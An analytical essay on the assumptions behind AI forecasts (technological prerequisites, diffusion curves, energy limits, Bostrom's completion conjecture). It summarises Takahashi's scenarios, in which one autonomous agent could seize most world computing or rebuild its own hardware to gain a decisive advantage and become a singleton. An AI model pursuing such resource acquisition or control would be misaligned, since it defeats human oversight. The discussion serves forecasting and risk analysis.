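# Technological dependencies and diffusion rates in forecasts of machine intelligence

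## What a long-range forecast of machine intelligence has to assume

Long-range forecasts of machine intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do work that now takes a human mind. They look years or decades ahead and usually give a date or range of dates. Forecasters base them on surveys of researchers, prediction markets, trends in computing and lists of the inventions still missing. The target is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

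A long-range forecast of machine intelligence requires assumptions about technology in general as well as about machines. Technologies depend on one another, so the date of one invention limits how early the next can come. Inventions also take time to spread, which economists call diffusion, so one laboratory may have a machine long before most firms use it.

The forecast date also depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues report, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. The median year for the full automation of labour was 2116. These answers seem inconsistent, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs.

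### Five questions behind one date

Suppose someone forecasts "human-level AI by 2040". The forecast could be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Is the capability physically possible? (A capability is something a machine can do, whatever the technology that does it.) The answer is yes or no and carries no date.
2. Will someone pay for it?
3. When does somebody first build it?
4. When do rival developers have it too?
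5. When do people and firms widely use it?

Knowing that a machine can do a task settles little about whether people will adopt it or who will profit. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that a system able in principle to match people in any domain may matter little to the economy if experts must spend a long time adapting it to each new one. A company might also reject a system that beats people in almost every case but fails catastrophically in the rest, for fear of lawsuits. The first company to build a technology does not always profit from it. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe how Xerox built the Alto, which they call the first personal computer, but never realised its commercial potential, and how Apple made the technology a success with the Macintosh.

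Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then it enters widely used products; then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The three stages do not include a separate one for rivals catching up, which matters a good deal to anyone asking who will have the capability.

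One review of forecasting methods concludes that most aim mainly at the demonstration of a capability, and fewer aim directly at deployment or social change. This focus reflects how the methods work. A prediction market has to name an event that somebody can verify, models based on computing power estimate when developers will have enough of it to train a sufficiently capable system, and trend extrapolation extends the record of test scores. The field has no model with validated parameters for how technical capability leads to social transformation. "Most" is a judgment about kinds of method, and the review is not presented as systematic. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

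### Three assumptions that fill the gaps

Someone who wants to get from the first of the five questions to the last has to assume a good deal that nobody can yet observe. Three assumptions do much of this work, and Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the English version of a Japanese paper of 2018, states them together. In plain words:

- Whatever the laws of physics allow, someone will eventually build, given enough resources.
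- Investment that promises to pay decides which of the possible technologies people build, and so which come first.
- An invention spreads at a constant rate, so that after a certain time others share it.

The first assumption implies that a physically possible machine will be built sooner or later, but doesn't establish in what year. The second settles whether someone will pay for it and, combined with figures for costs and returns, also helps estimate when the first machine will appear. The third covers both rival developers and ordinary users, who may behave differently.

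Economically rational investment means spending whose expected return, discounted for the wait, exceeds its cost. For example, a hypothetical project costs $10 billion now and has a one-in-five chance of paying $100 billion, so the expected payment is $20 billion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that payment is worth about $7.5 billion today if it comes in twenty years, and the investor declines. If it comes in ten years, it is worth about $12.3 billion today, and the investor goes ahead. Other people's inventions may shorten the wait in this way without changing the technology's eventual value.

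### Routes and prerequisites

In discussing the second assumption, Takahashi adds that technologies depend on one another, and that nobody would have developed the telephone without the microphone. A prerequisite is a technology or discovery that must exist before someone can build another technology. A route is a set of prerequisites that together would yield a capability, and a capability may have several routes.

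A route is complete when its slowest prerequisite is ready and engineers have put the parts together. The capability arrives with its earliest complete route. In symbols, let p₁, …, pₙ be the years in which the prerequisites of a route are ready, and let a be the number of years that assembly takes once the last part is in hand. Then

route date R = max(p₁, …, pₙ) + a

and, if there are m routes with dates R₁, …, Rₘ,

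capability date = min(R₁, …, Rₘ).

Forecasters easily forget the term *a*. Brundage gives the example of a customer service job that needs both sight and language. Having one system with impressive perception and another with impressive language does not show that one machine can do the job, because nobody knows in advance how easily the two abilities will combine.

Take as an illustration a robot that can do all the chores in a house. Every date in the table is invented.

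| Route | Prerequisites and year ready | Assembly | Route complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the robot learns from recordings of people | cheap robot hands 2031; recordings 2034; learning method 2038 | 2 years | 2040 |
| B: the robot practises in simulation | cheap robot hands 2031; fast chips 2035; accurate simulator 2044 | 1 year | 2045 |

The household robot arrives in 2040, by route A. If a donor pays to have the recordings ready in 2029 instead of 2034, the robot still arrives in 2040, because route A also needs the learning method, which isn't ready until 2038. Paying to have the simulator ready four years early, in 2040, doesn't help either, because route B is then complete in 2041, a year after route A. Having the learning method ready six years early, in 2032, brings the robot forward by only four years, to 2036, because the recordings aren't ready until 2034.

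Delays work differently. If the learning method slips to 2050, the robot still arrives in 2045 by the second route, simulation. But both routes need robot hands, so if the hands aren't ready until 2050, the robot is delayed until 2051.

Dates in real forecasts are uncertain, and putting the average date of each part into the formulas gives the wrong answer. Suppose two prerequisites are each equally likely to be ready in 2030 or 2040, independently of one another, so that each has an average date of 2035. The chance that both are ready by 2030 is only one in four, so a route that needs both is ready on average in mid-2037, before adding any time for assembly. If there are instead two alternative routes with the same odds, the earlier one is ready on average in mid-2032. A forecaster who works from average dates will therefore tend to predict too early a date for a route with many parts, and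 too late a date for a capability that can be reached by many routes.

A technology with many components can look out of reach for a long time and then come within reach rather quickly. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) treats a technology as a set of distinct components, which may be objects, procedures or skills. In its model, inventors hold n of N possible components. If the components turn up in random order and N is large, the chance that inventors hold all c components of a given technology is roughly (n/N)^c. When they hold half of all components, that chance is about 50 per cent for a technology with one component and 3 per cent for a technology with five. When they hold nine tenths, the chance for the technology with five components rises to about 59 per cent.

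In the household robot example, no prerequisite affected when another would arrive, but often one does. As Brundage observes, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Faster hardware may therefore bring the forecast date forward even when hardware is not the slowest part. Patents give some evidence of such links. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) found that a technology tends to progress faster when the technologies it relies on do. Knowing the future innovation rates of neighbouring technologies improved predictions by 28 per cent on average over simpler models that left out the network of links between technologies. Forecasters don't know those future rates, so the figure is better evidence that technologies progress together than that anyone can predict their progress.

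A long-range forecast of machine intelligence assumes that the forecaster knows the prerequisites. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) maps technological prerequisites from the scientific literature and tests whether language models can rank a target technology's true prerequisites highest among 100 candidates. The correct answers come from links in published work, so they reflect routes that researchers have already taken, but a forecaster of machine intelligence also needs to know the routes that nobody has taken yet.

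### Three readings of a constant rate

The phrase "a constant rate of diffusion" can be read in at least three ways, which give very different dates. In each, t is the number of years since the invention, and the share is the fraction of possible adopters who have it.

The simplest reading is that the lag is constant. Everyone else gets the invention T years after its first builder, so the share who have it jumps from almost zero to 100%. Takahashi's wording, that others share the invention "after a certain time", is closest to this reading. If T = 3 and a household robot is first built in 2040, every rival has it in 2043. This reading fits a handful of competing developers better than millions of households.

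Alternatively, the chance of adoption is constant. Everyone who does not yet have the invention has the same chance of taking it up in any given year, and

share = 1 − e^(−λt),

where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718) and λ is the rate of adoption per year among those who remain. With λ = 0.1, about 10 per cent have it after one year, 39 per cent after five and 63 per cent after ten. Adoption is fastest at the very start and slows from then on, because fewer and fewer people are left to adopt.

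Under logistic growth, finally, the constant is a growth parameter:

share = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

K is the ceiling, the largest share that will ever adopt. The parameter r sets how steeply the curve climbs, and t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half of K. The curve is S-shaped. With r fixed at 0.5, for example, the share at first grows by about 65 per cent a year, and this growth rate falls towards zero as the share nears K.

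The table sets the three side by side, again with invented values.

| Years since invention | Fixed lag, T = 3 | Constant chance, λ = 0.1 | Logistic, K = 0.8, r = 0.5, t₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only the first builder | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 39% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 86% | 79% |

Both curves are special cases of an equation that Frank Bass proposed in 1969 for the sales of new products. Langrené and colleagues write it as dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF), where F is the share of adopters, p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how readily they imitate others. The equation gives the constant-chance curve, with λ = p, when there is no imitation (q = 0). It gives the logistic curve, with a ceiling of 1 and r = q, when there is only imitation (p = 0) and somebody already has the product. Ceilings can be very low. The keyboard layout that A. Dvorak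 invented in 1932 has never caught on, although Langrené and colleagues consider it much better than the usual one.

The S-shape has the better record when applied to users. In *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic literature, Geroski calls it the dominant stylised fact about how the use of new technologies grows over time. Household solar power is a recent example. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted the Bass equation to growth from June 2016 on and found p consistent with zero, so the logistic curve fitted just as well.

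The rate r may vary even when a logistic curve fits the data well. In *The Role of Exogenous and Endogenous Learning and Economic Factors*, the economists Karshenas and Stoneman (1990) set out what the curve requires by treating a new product as an infection. Of N people, S already own the product. The others meet owners in proportion to S/N and adopt it at a constant rate β, which gives β(S/N)(N − S) new owners a year. For this to hold, everyone must mix with everyone else, all must be equally susceptible, and owners must never stop influencing others. Karshenas and Stoneman let β vary with income, price and credit conditions, and let the influence of existing owners wear off. Their model described the spread of colour television in Britain better than existing models did. They also noted that curves with widely different forecasts often fit the same data equally well.

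People disagree about whether r would stay constant for AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect rapid diffusion argue that highly capable systems could solve the problems of their own deployment, so r would rise as the systems improved. They can point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Those who expect slow diffusion answer that sign-ups are the wrong measure and that regulation, liability and the reorganisation of firms will determine the pace of adoption. Their precedent is the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption.

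## Takahashi's scenarios of 2018: the assumptions used together

Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, presented his scenarios in Japanese in June 2018, at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He sorts the possible long-run outcomes of machine intelligence into four types and looks for the branch points where they diverge. He gives no dates, and writes that his purpose is "not to predict the future". But his branch points rest on the same assumptions as many dated forecasts, because whether one machine can dominate all others depends partly on how long its rivals take to catch up.

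Takahashi's fourth assumption, after those already described about physics, investment and diffusion, is that competitors may become unequal in power for a while, but the imbalance eventually settles into an equilibrium. A chance event can still permanently move the world from one scenario to another.

Takahashi's investment assumption refers to "economic or other benefits", so it isn't limited to profit. It would still hold if a government paid for a weapon that never earned any money. Takahashi adopts all four assumptions without defending them, to keep the discussion on the branch points. The equilibrium assumption is a strong one, since wealth and power often help their owners gain more of both.

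### Six constraints on machines

Takahashi lists six constraints that might hold machines back. The first is autonomy, the ability to work without human instruction. He ties it to versatility because a machine that copes with exceptions and changing surroundings needs less help. Materialists hold that a system computationally identical to the connections in a human brain would think as well as the brain does. If they are right, no law of physics forbids a machine as versatile as a human. Nobody had established what further technology such a machine would need or what it would cost. Researchers also disagreed about how much of human versatility comes from having a body and learning from the world.

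Another constraint concerns self-improvement, or whether a machine can use a fixed amount of computing power to design another that is faster or more able than itself. Takahashi treats this as an engineering problem that depends on whether the design divides into modules. A machine with ten modules and ten possible versions of each has ten billion possible combinations, but if engineers can judge each module separately, a hundred tests are enough. He notes that nobody had tested whether a machine of human-level intelligence can have such a modular design, or whether the brain has one.

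The constraint on energy comes from thermodynamics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Physical infrastructure is a related constraint, because once a machine's software is well optimised, it can improve much further with the same resources only by getting better hardware. Hardware that exploits new physical effects requires experiments, and an experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies. Simulation can be quicker when the physics is familiar. But to find new properties of a material, a simulation usually has to model the material in finer detail than the phenomenon of interest, and then it tends to run slower than reality.

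Relative advantage concerns a machine's ability to dominate other agents, which requires predicting what they will do before they do it. Prediction problems can grow very fast. If each further step of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten, a thousand times the computing power allows only three more steps. Takahashi concludes that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains, so a machine would need an overwhelming lead to be sure of its advantage. This follows for problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, but it is too strong for the polynomial problems he also mentions. If the work grows with the square of the number of variables, for example, a hundred times the computing power can handle ten times as many variables.

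The last constraint is locality. No known signal travels faster than light, so a machine spread over a large area responds slowly. Between opposite sides of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres apart, a message and its reply take at least 0.13 seconds, slightly longer than the tenth of a second that Takahashi gives for a human brain's response. A machine could place copies of itself around the world and let each act alone, but keeping the copies in agreement takes time. He cites two theorems about networks of computers. One shows that when a network breaks into pieces, its computers cannot all keep answering requests and keep their data consistent. The other shows that a single failed process can prevent the rest from reaching agreement in any guaranteed time. He concedes that, in practice, waiting long enough often overcomes both difficulties.

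### From constraints to scenarios

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Takahashi takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it more specifically as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by opponents. A single agent with this advantage is a singleton. The four scenarios differ in whether machines become autonomous and whether one of them gains such an advantage.

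| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Upper-bound | Machines designed by people, and their descendants, stay below human level and never operate without instructions |
| Ecosystem | Many autonomous agents depend on one another; technical limits keep any of them from a decisive advantage |
| Multipolar | A decisive advantage is technically possible, but treaties, politics or the agents' dealings with one another prevent it |
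| Singleton | One agent gains a decisive advantage |

The path through the scenarios can be put as three questions.

1. Does any machine learn to perceive, judge and act without human instruction? People might design such a machine directly, or they might design a less able one that improves its own structure until it can. If both ways fail, the result is the upper-bound scenario.
2. Can an autonomous agent get past all the remaining constraints? If it can't, the result is an ecosystem.
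3. Does anything other than a technical limit stop it? If so, the world is multipolar, at least for a time. Otherwise there is a singleton.

Takahashi describes two ways past the constraints. In an outward intelligence explosion, an agent gains control of most of the world's computing resources, which requires overcoming the constraints on locality and relative advantage. In an inward explosion, the agent repeatedly rebuilds its own hardware and expands a small initial lead exponentially. Takahashi regards the conditions under which a self-rebuilding machine could arise as the critical issue for the inward path.

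The answer to the third question may depend on how the agents are designed. Better predictions help with almost any goal, so Takahashi expects autonomous agents to tend to acquire computers, sensors and other means of prediction. A multipolar world may last if designers can limit this tendency, but otherwise it may still become a singleton later.

The machines in the ecosystem scenario may be less intelligent than people, equally intelligent or more so, and even fairly simple machines belong to it if they act on their own. People could not switch such an ecosystem off, because they would depend on it as they now depend on power grids. Takahashi expects autonomous machines to spread quickly once they exist, since a machine that needs fewer instructions saves more labour. His later paper *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* takes up the same idea. It proposes seven levels of autonomy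 for AI systems that do scientific research, on the ground that their usefulness depends on how far they reduce human work.

### What the assumptions rule out

Without the assumptions there would be more than four outcomes. The assumptions about physics and investment rule out a technology that is possible and profitable but never built, either because nobody thought of it or because everyone found it repugnant. The assumption about diffusion rules out one builder keeping an invention secret forever. Under the assumption about equilibrium, a head start in money or territory fades unless an accident makes it permanent. The constraints alone then determine whether the outcome is the upper-bound scenario, the ecosystem or one of the two scenarios in which a decisive advantage is technically possible.

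Which of those two occurs depends on politics, which is harder to reconcile with the assumptions. If a decisive advantage is attainable and very valuable to its holder, the investment assumption seems to imply that somebody will pursue it. Treaties can prevent this only by making the attempt a bad investment, for example through penalties or a credible threat of retaliation.

The upper-bound scenario also fits awkwardly with the assumptions. Takahashi describes it as a fundamental limit, yet he argues that physics does not forbid a machine as versatile as a human. If he is right about the physics, and his assumptions hold, the limit must be economic, and machines can stay below human level permanently only because better ones would cost more than they are worth. He does say that nobody knows whether a machine as versatile as a human is possible at a realistic cost.

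Evidence since 2018 makes a ceiling at human level less plausible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI need not stop improving when it matches the most capable people. They cite protein structure prediction and chess, where the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 against a human record of 2882. They also cite a trend from specialised systems towards general ones, and report that they searched for a principled argument that progress should stop at the human level but found none. This evidence concerns ability more than autonomy, since a chess program that beats everyone still does only what its operators ask.

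### How a constant lag can give a growing lead

Under the diffusion assumption, a leader has limited time to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. Suppose that rivals repeat the leader's progress exactly T months later, and that capability doubles every d months. The leader's capability then doubles T/d times during the lag, so

leader's advantage = 2^(T/d).

The table gives the advantage when rivals are always four months behind.

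| Doubling time d | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 12 days | about 1,000 times |

If progress speeds up, the leader therefore pulls further ahead in capability, even though its rivals still reach any given level only four months later. "Capability" here has to mean something that can double, such as the computing power a machine can use, unlike a test score of 60 per cent.

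Takahashi thinks that a singleton needs orders of magnitude more computing power than any other agent. If, for example, it needs a thousand times more, that is about ten doublings. A leader whose capability doubles every four months would then need a 40-month lead over its rivals. With a lead of only four months, its capability would have to double about every 12 days. Researchers can measure how long rivals take to catch up, as they have done for language models, but nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive.

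The constraint on relative advantage makes the leader's task harder. If each step of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten, 16 times the computing power gives the leader only 1.2 extra steps, and a thousand times gives it three. The computing advantage grows exponentially with T/d, but the number of extra steps grows only linearly, at about 0.3 × T/d.

The number of rivals matters too, because a singleton has to stay ahead of the fastest of them. If ten rivals each have the same chance of catching up in any month, independently of one another, and each takes twelve months on average, the first catches up after 1.2 months on average. Rivals who all face the same obstacle, such as a chip shortage, would not be independent, and the leader would probably have longer.

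T may also change. A leader could lengthen the lag by keeping its methods secret, and rivals could shorten it by theft or by hiring the leader's staff. Takahashi's assumption of a constant rate excludes these changes, though they could matter as much as the speed of progress.

### Accidents that become permanent

A singleton can also arise by chance. An agent may gain extra resources by luck and come close to a decisive advantage. Others would normally catch up, but if the agent first makes the right technical advance or acquires enough further resources, its advantage becomes decisive and the world never returns to equilibrium. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident", a term he takes from the biochemist Christian de Duve's work on the history of life.

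Suppose that 16 times the computing power of any rival would be decisive, that the lag is three months and that capability doubles every month. The leader is then normally eight times ahead, which is not enough. If a competitor's largest data centre burns down, or the leader unexpectedly gains access to twice as many computers, the ratio may reach 16 for a few weeks, which could be enough to make the outcome permanent. Without such an event, the leader would never reach that ratio, even with the same technology and rates of progress.

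The lag in inventions and the lag in resources may also differ. A rival that obtains the leader's design after three months may need several years to obtain as many chips and power stations. Takahashi's diffusion assumption covers the design, and his equilibrium assumption covers the chips. If rivals acquire resources much more slowly than designs, sharing an invention does little to close a gap in power, and an accident has more time to become permanent.

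### The energy cost of a brain's worth of computing

Energy is the constraint that Takahashi quantifies. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. This limit is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature (300 kelvins). He gives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a switching operation in a modern computer, which is about 3,500 times the limit, and rounds this ratio up to 10,000.

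A floating-point operation is a sum or product of numbers that may have a fractional part. Takahashi estimates that such an operation on N-bit numbers loses about N bits of information in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one. He takes N = 10 and arrives at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is about ten times too high by his own formula. With logarithms to base 2, N log N is about 33 bits, and 33 times the Landauer limit is about 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

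This error does not weaken his conclusion. He assumes that a human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. That is a thousand times his published minimum and about ten thousand times the corrected minimum, so physics does not prevent an ordinary device from doing as much computing as a brain.

Takahashi also concludes that performance far beyond the human level would take a lot of energy on conventional digital computers. The Landauer limit does not support this, because at the corrected minimum, a million times his figure for the brain would take about one kilowatt, roughly as much as a microwave oven. The conclusion does hold for the chips that people can buy.

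According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can do 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, counting all the data centre's power. This is about 140 times the energy per operation in Takahashi's brain and about two million times the minimum that his formula gives for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, a million brains' worth of computing would take 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

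The figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain is very uncertain. In a 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith reached a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ by one of his methods, which estimates the computing needed to reproduce what the brain's mechanisms do. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The table shows what the estimates imply if the brain uses 10 watts.

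| Operations per second | Energy per operation in the brain | Power needed with Rubin chips | Minimum power by the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10⁻¹² joules | 1.4 watts | 0.001 milliwatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 140 watts | 0.1 milliwatts |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ joules | 1,400 watts | 1 milliwatt |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 14,000 watts | 10 milliwatts |

On the lowest estimate, current chips already use less energy per operation than the brain. Even on the highest, the brain uses about a thousand times the theoretical minimum, so the physical conclusion holds across the range. Whether a machine with enough computing power would think like a person is a separate question that depends on its design, which falls under the constraint on autonomy.

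### How distant the physical limits are

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. Takahashi notes that quantum computers and some molecular processes can in principle avoid it because they are reversible, but nobody knows when useful machines of this kind will be available. He considers the speed of light a much stricter limit. If neither limit mattered, the only remaining obstacles between autonomous machines and a singleton would be the rebuilding of hardware and the need for relative advantage.

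Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argue that physical limits on computation are too far away to affect when AI reaches the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They rely on two calculations. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived the greatest possible performance of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and the constants of quantum and thermal physics. Computing power that doubles every 18 months would reach that limit by 2250. Krauss and Starkman considered all the computing a civilisation could ever do in an expanding universe, and put the limit about 600 years away. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030, long before either limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly rates it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits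 will prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that the historical trend in processor efficiency would reach the Landauer limit in 15 to 60 years. Conventional chips are likely to stop improving well before then. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient the present kind of chip can become. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, an operation switches at least 30 transistors, and each switch also has to charge a length of wire. Wires already account for much of the energy chips use. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation.

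From these combined energy requirements, Ho and colleagues derived a best estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. Adjusted for numerical precision, this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years, so chips would reach the limit in the late 2030s.

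The DeepMind argument works for AI that arrives by 2030, but someone who expects it in 2047, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, can't ignore chip efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes ceilings on both hardware and software efficiency. Progress in the model slows gradually as it approaches each ceiling, so a limit can affect a forecast before progress reaches it.

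Total computing can keep growing after chips reach a limit on efficiency, because companies can build more power stations. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year, while chips were becoming about 40 per cent more efficient each year. Together, these trends would multiply the available computing by 2.8 each year, other things being equal. If efficiency stopped improving, computing would still double each year for as long as the power supply kept doubling.

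Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which cost $30,000 to buy, used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips become much cheaper but electricity doesn't, energy will account for most of the cost of computing, and the limit on efficiency will restrict how much computing a given budget can buy. The energy constraint would then affect forecasts through the investment assumption, because a physically possible machine may no longer be worth the electricity it uses.

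Construction may cause delays much sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI software that improves itself but needs chips and power that take time to build. The results depend on the ratio of available to required computing capacity at the moment when the software alone would reach AGI. With eight times the required capacity, construction stays ahead of the software. With twice the required capacity, AGI arrives on time, but the step from AGI to superintelligence takes longer because superintelligence needs more computing. With three quarters of the required capacity, both AGI and superintelligence arrive late.

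## Bostrom's conjecture that every important possible capability will be obtained

Takahashi assumes, without defending it, that someone will eventually build whatever physics allows. Nine years earlier, in *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) argued for a more cautious version of the idea, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

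He also gives a weaker version, in which people eventually obtain most of these capabilities. He adds that someone may find the general idea plausible without believing that the conjecture is strictly true, and can then look for exceptions.

### What the qualifications mean

The conjecture is about capabilities, whereas Takahashi's assumption is about technologies. Once any technology lets machines translate speech, the conjecture holds for that capability, even if nobody ever builds a good translator from hand-written grammar rules.

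"Some possible technology" means at least one technology that is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone can build it today. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, for any useful information that people can pass on. Sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and the knowledge of how to make a tractor all count.

Bostrom does not define "important basic", but the conjecture would be hard to believe without those words. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) mentions the task of turning a structure like the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself. Presumably no law of physics forbids this, but nobody may ever bother to develop the means. The EA Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the qualification and extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. However, the qualification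 lets a defender of the conjecture dismiss any capability that never arrives as unimportant.

### Why neglected capabilities would still arrive

Bostrom accepts that research funding affects which capabilities come sooner, but he argues that the neglected ones will come anyway. People may reach them by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, if nobody pays for research on robots that fold laundry, a robot designed for warehouses may turn out to fold laundry too, or cameras and motors may become so cheap that a few hobbyists can build a laundry robot.

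Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The way someone pours determines where the sand piles up first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills.

The conjecture implies only that each important basic capability has at least one route that people will complete at some finite date, which could be 2040 or 12040. It leaves the order open, unlike a claim from 2025 that the order of inventions is fixed. It also does not imply that anyone will use a capability. If one laboratory built a machine that could do all office work and every government banned it, the conjecture would still hold for that machine. Bostrom notes that the consequences of obtaining every important capability may depend on the order in which people develop the technologies, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance.

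### How it could fail

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as other research continues, for example if every society declined to develop it.

Bostrom argues that people can complete any number of difficult steps toward a technology, given enough time, if each step is feasible. To remain unreachable, a technology would have to be so complex and so intolerant of errors that engineers could neither create it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. Takahashi raises the same problem about self-improving machines whose design does not divide into modules. Bostrom adds that a barrier to one technology would not by itself stop humanity from radically changing its own condition. He considers it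 unlikely that similar barriers block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route.

Bostrom's argument assumes that progress does not fade too quickly. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If this continued forever with a constant number of researchers, all future progress would add up to about 19 years' worth at today's rate (13/ln 2). Any capability that needed more progress than that would stay out of reach, even if research never ceased. To keep progress at today's rate, the number of researchers would have to double every 13 years. Human populations can't grow that fast forever, although machines that do research might make up the difference for a time.

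The conjecture assumes that research continues, but research could also stop, for instance if humanity died out. This would make the conjecture irrelevant without making it false. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. He warns that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

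Humanity might instead give up technological development altogether. Bostrom thinks this would be difficult, because people everywhere would have to become willing to stop, no country or underground group could be allowed to continue, and the decision would have to last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement methods such as worldwide surveillance or mind control might themselves transform human life. Giving up a single technology is easier, but research on other technologies would continue, so the conjecture's condition would still hold and the conjecture could be false.

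### Deutsch's claim about knowledge

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, makes a related claim in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable given the right knowledge. One of his examples is a simple nuclear fusion reactor. Nobody could yet build one, but physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so he regarded building one as a matter of knowing how.

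The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reprints part of Deutsch's argument. He argues that if technology could never achieve some transformation, whatever anyone knew, that fact would be a regularity of nature with an explanation. It would therefore be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the transformation.

The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the objection that Deutsch's claim looks like a tautology, since people who know how to solve a problem obviously know how to solve it. But the claim has content, because Deutsch holds that the laws of physics are the only barrier to knowledge. According to Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019), he believes that knowledge can grow indefinitely through repeated guesses and refutations, without ever reaching certainty.

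Even so, Deutsch claims less than Bostrom. He holds that people can solve their problems but doesn't guarantee that they will. A safe with a 100-digit combination shows the difference. Anyone who knows the combination can open it at once, but trying every combination at a billion a second would take about 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If the knowledge needed for some capability were as hard to find, Deutsch could be right and Bostrom wrong.

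*Constructor Theory* defines possibility more precisely. A task is a transformation of physical systems from certain starting states to certain end states, and a constructor is anything that can cause the transformation and remain able to do so again. The task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Deutsch also conjectures that a network of possible tasks is possible if the outputs of each are suitable inputs for the next. This supports Bostrom's view that a long series of feasible steps is no permanent barrier. But Deutsch presents his theory as describing which transformations something can cause, whereas physics usually aims to predict what will happen.

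### Why no finite wait refutes the conjecture

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that the empirical content of a law lies in the testable outcomes it forbids. The conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it. Bostrom's conjecture forbids only that research continues and an important possible capability never arrives. Nobody could observe this outcome, because a capability still missing in the year 3000 might arrive in 3001.

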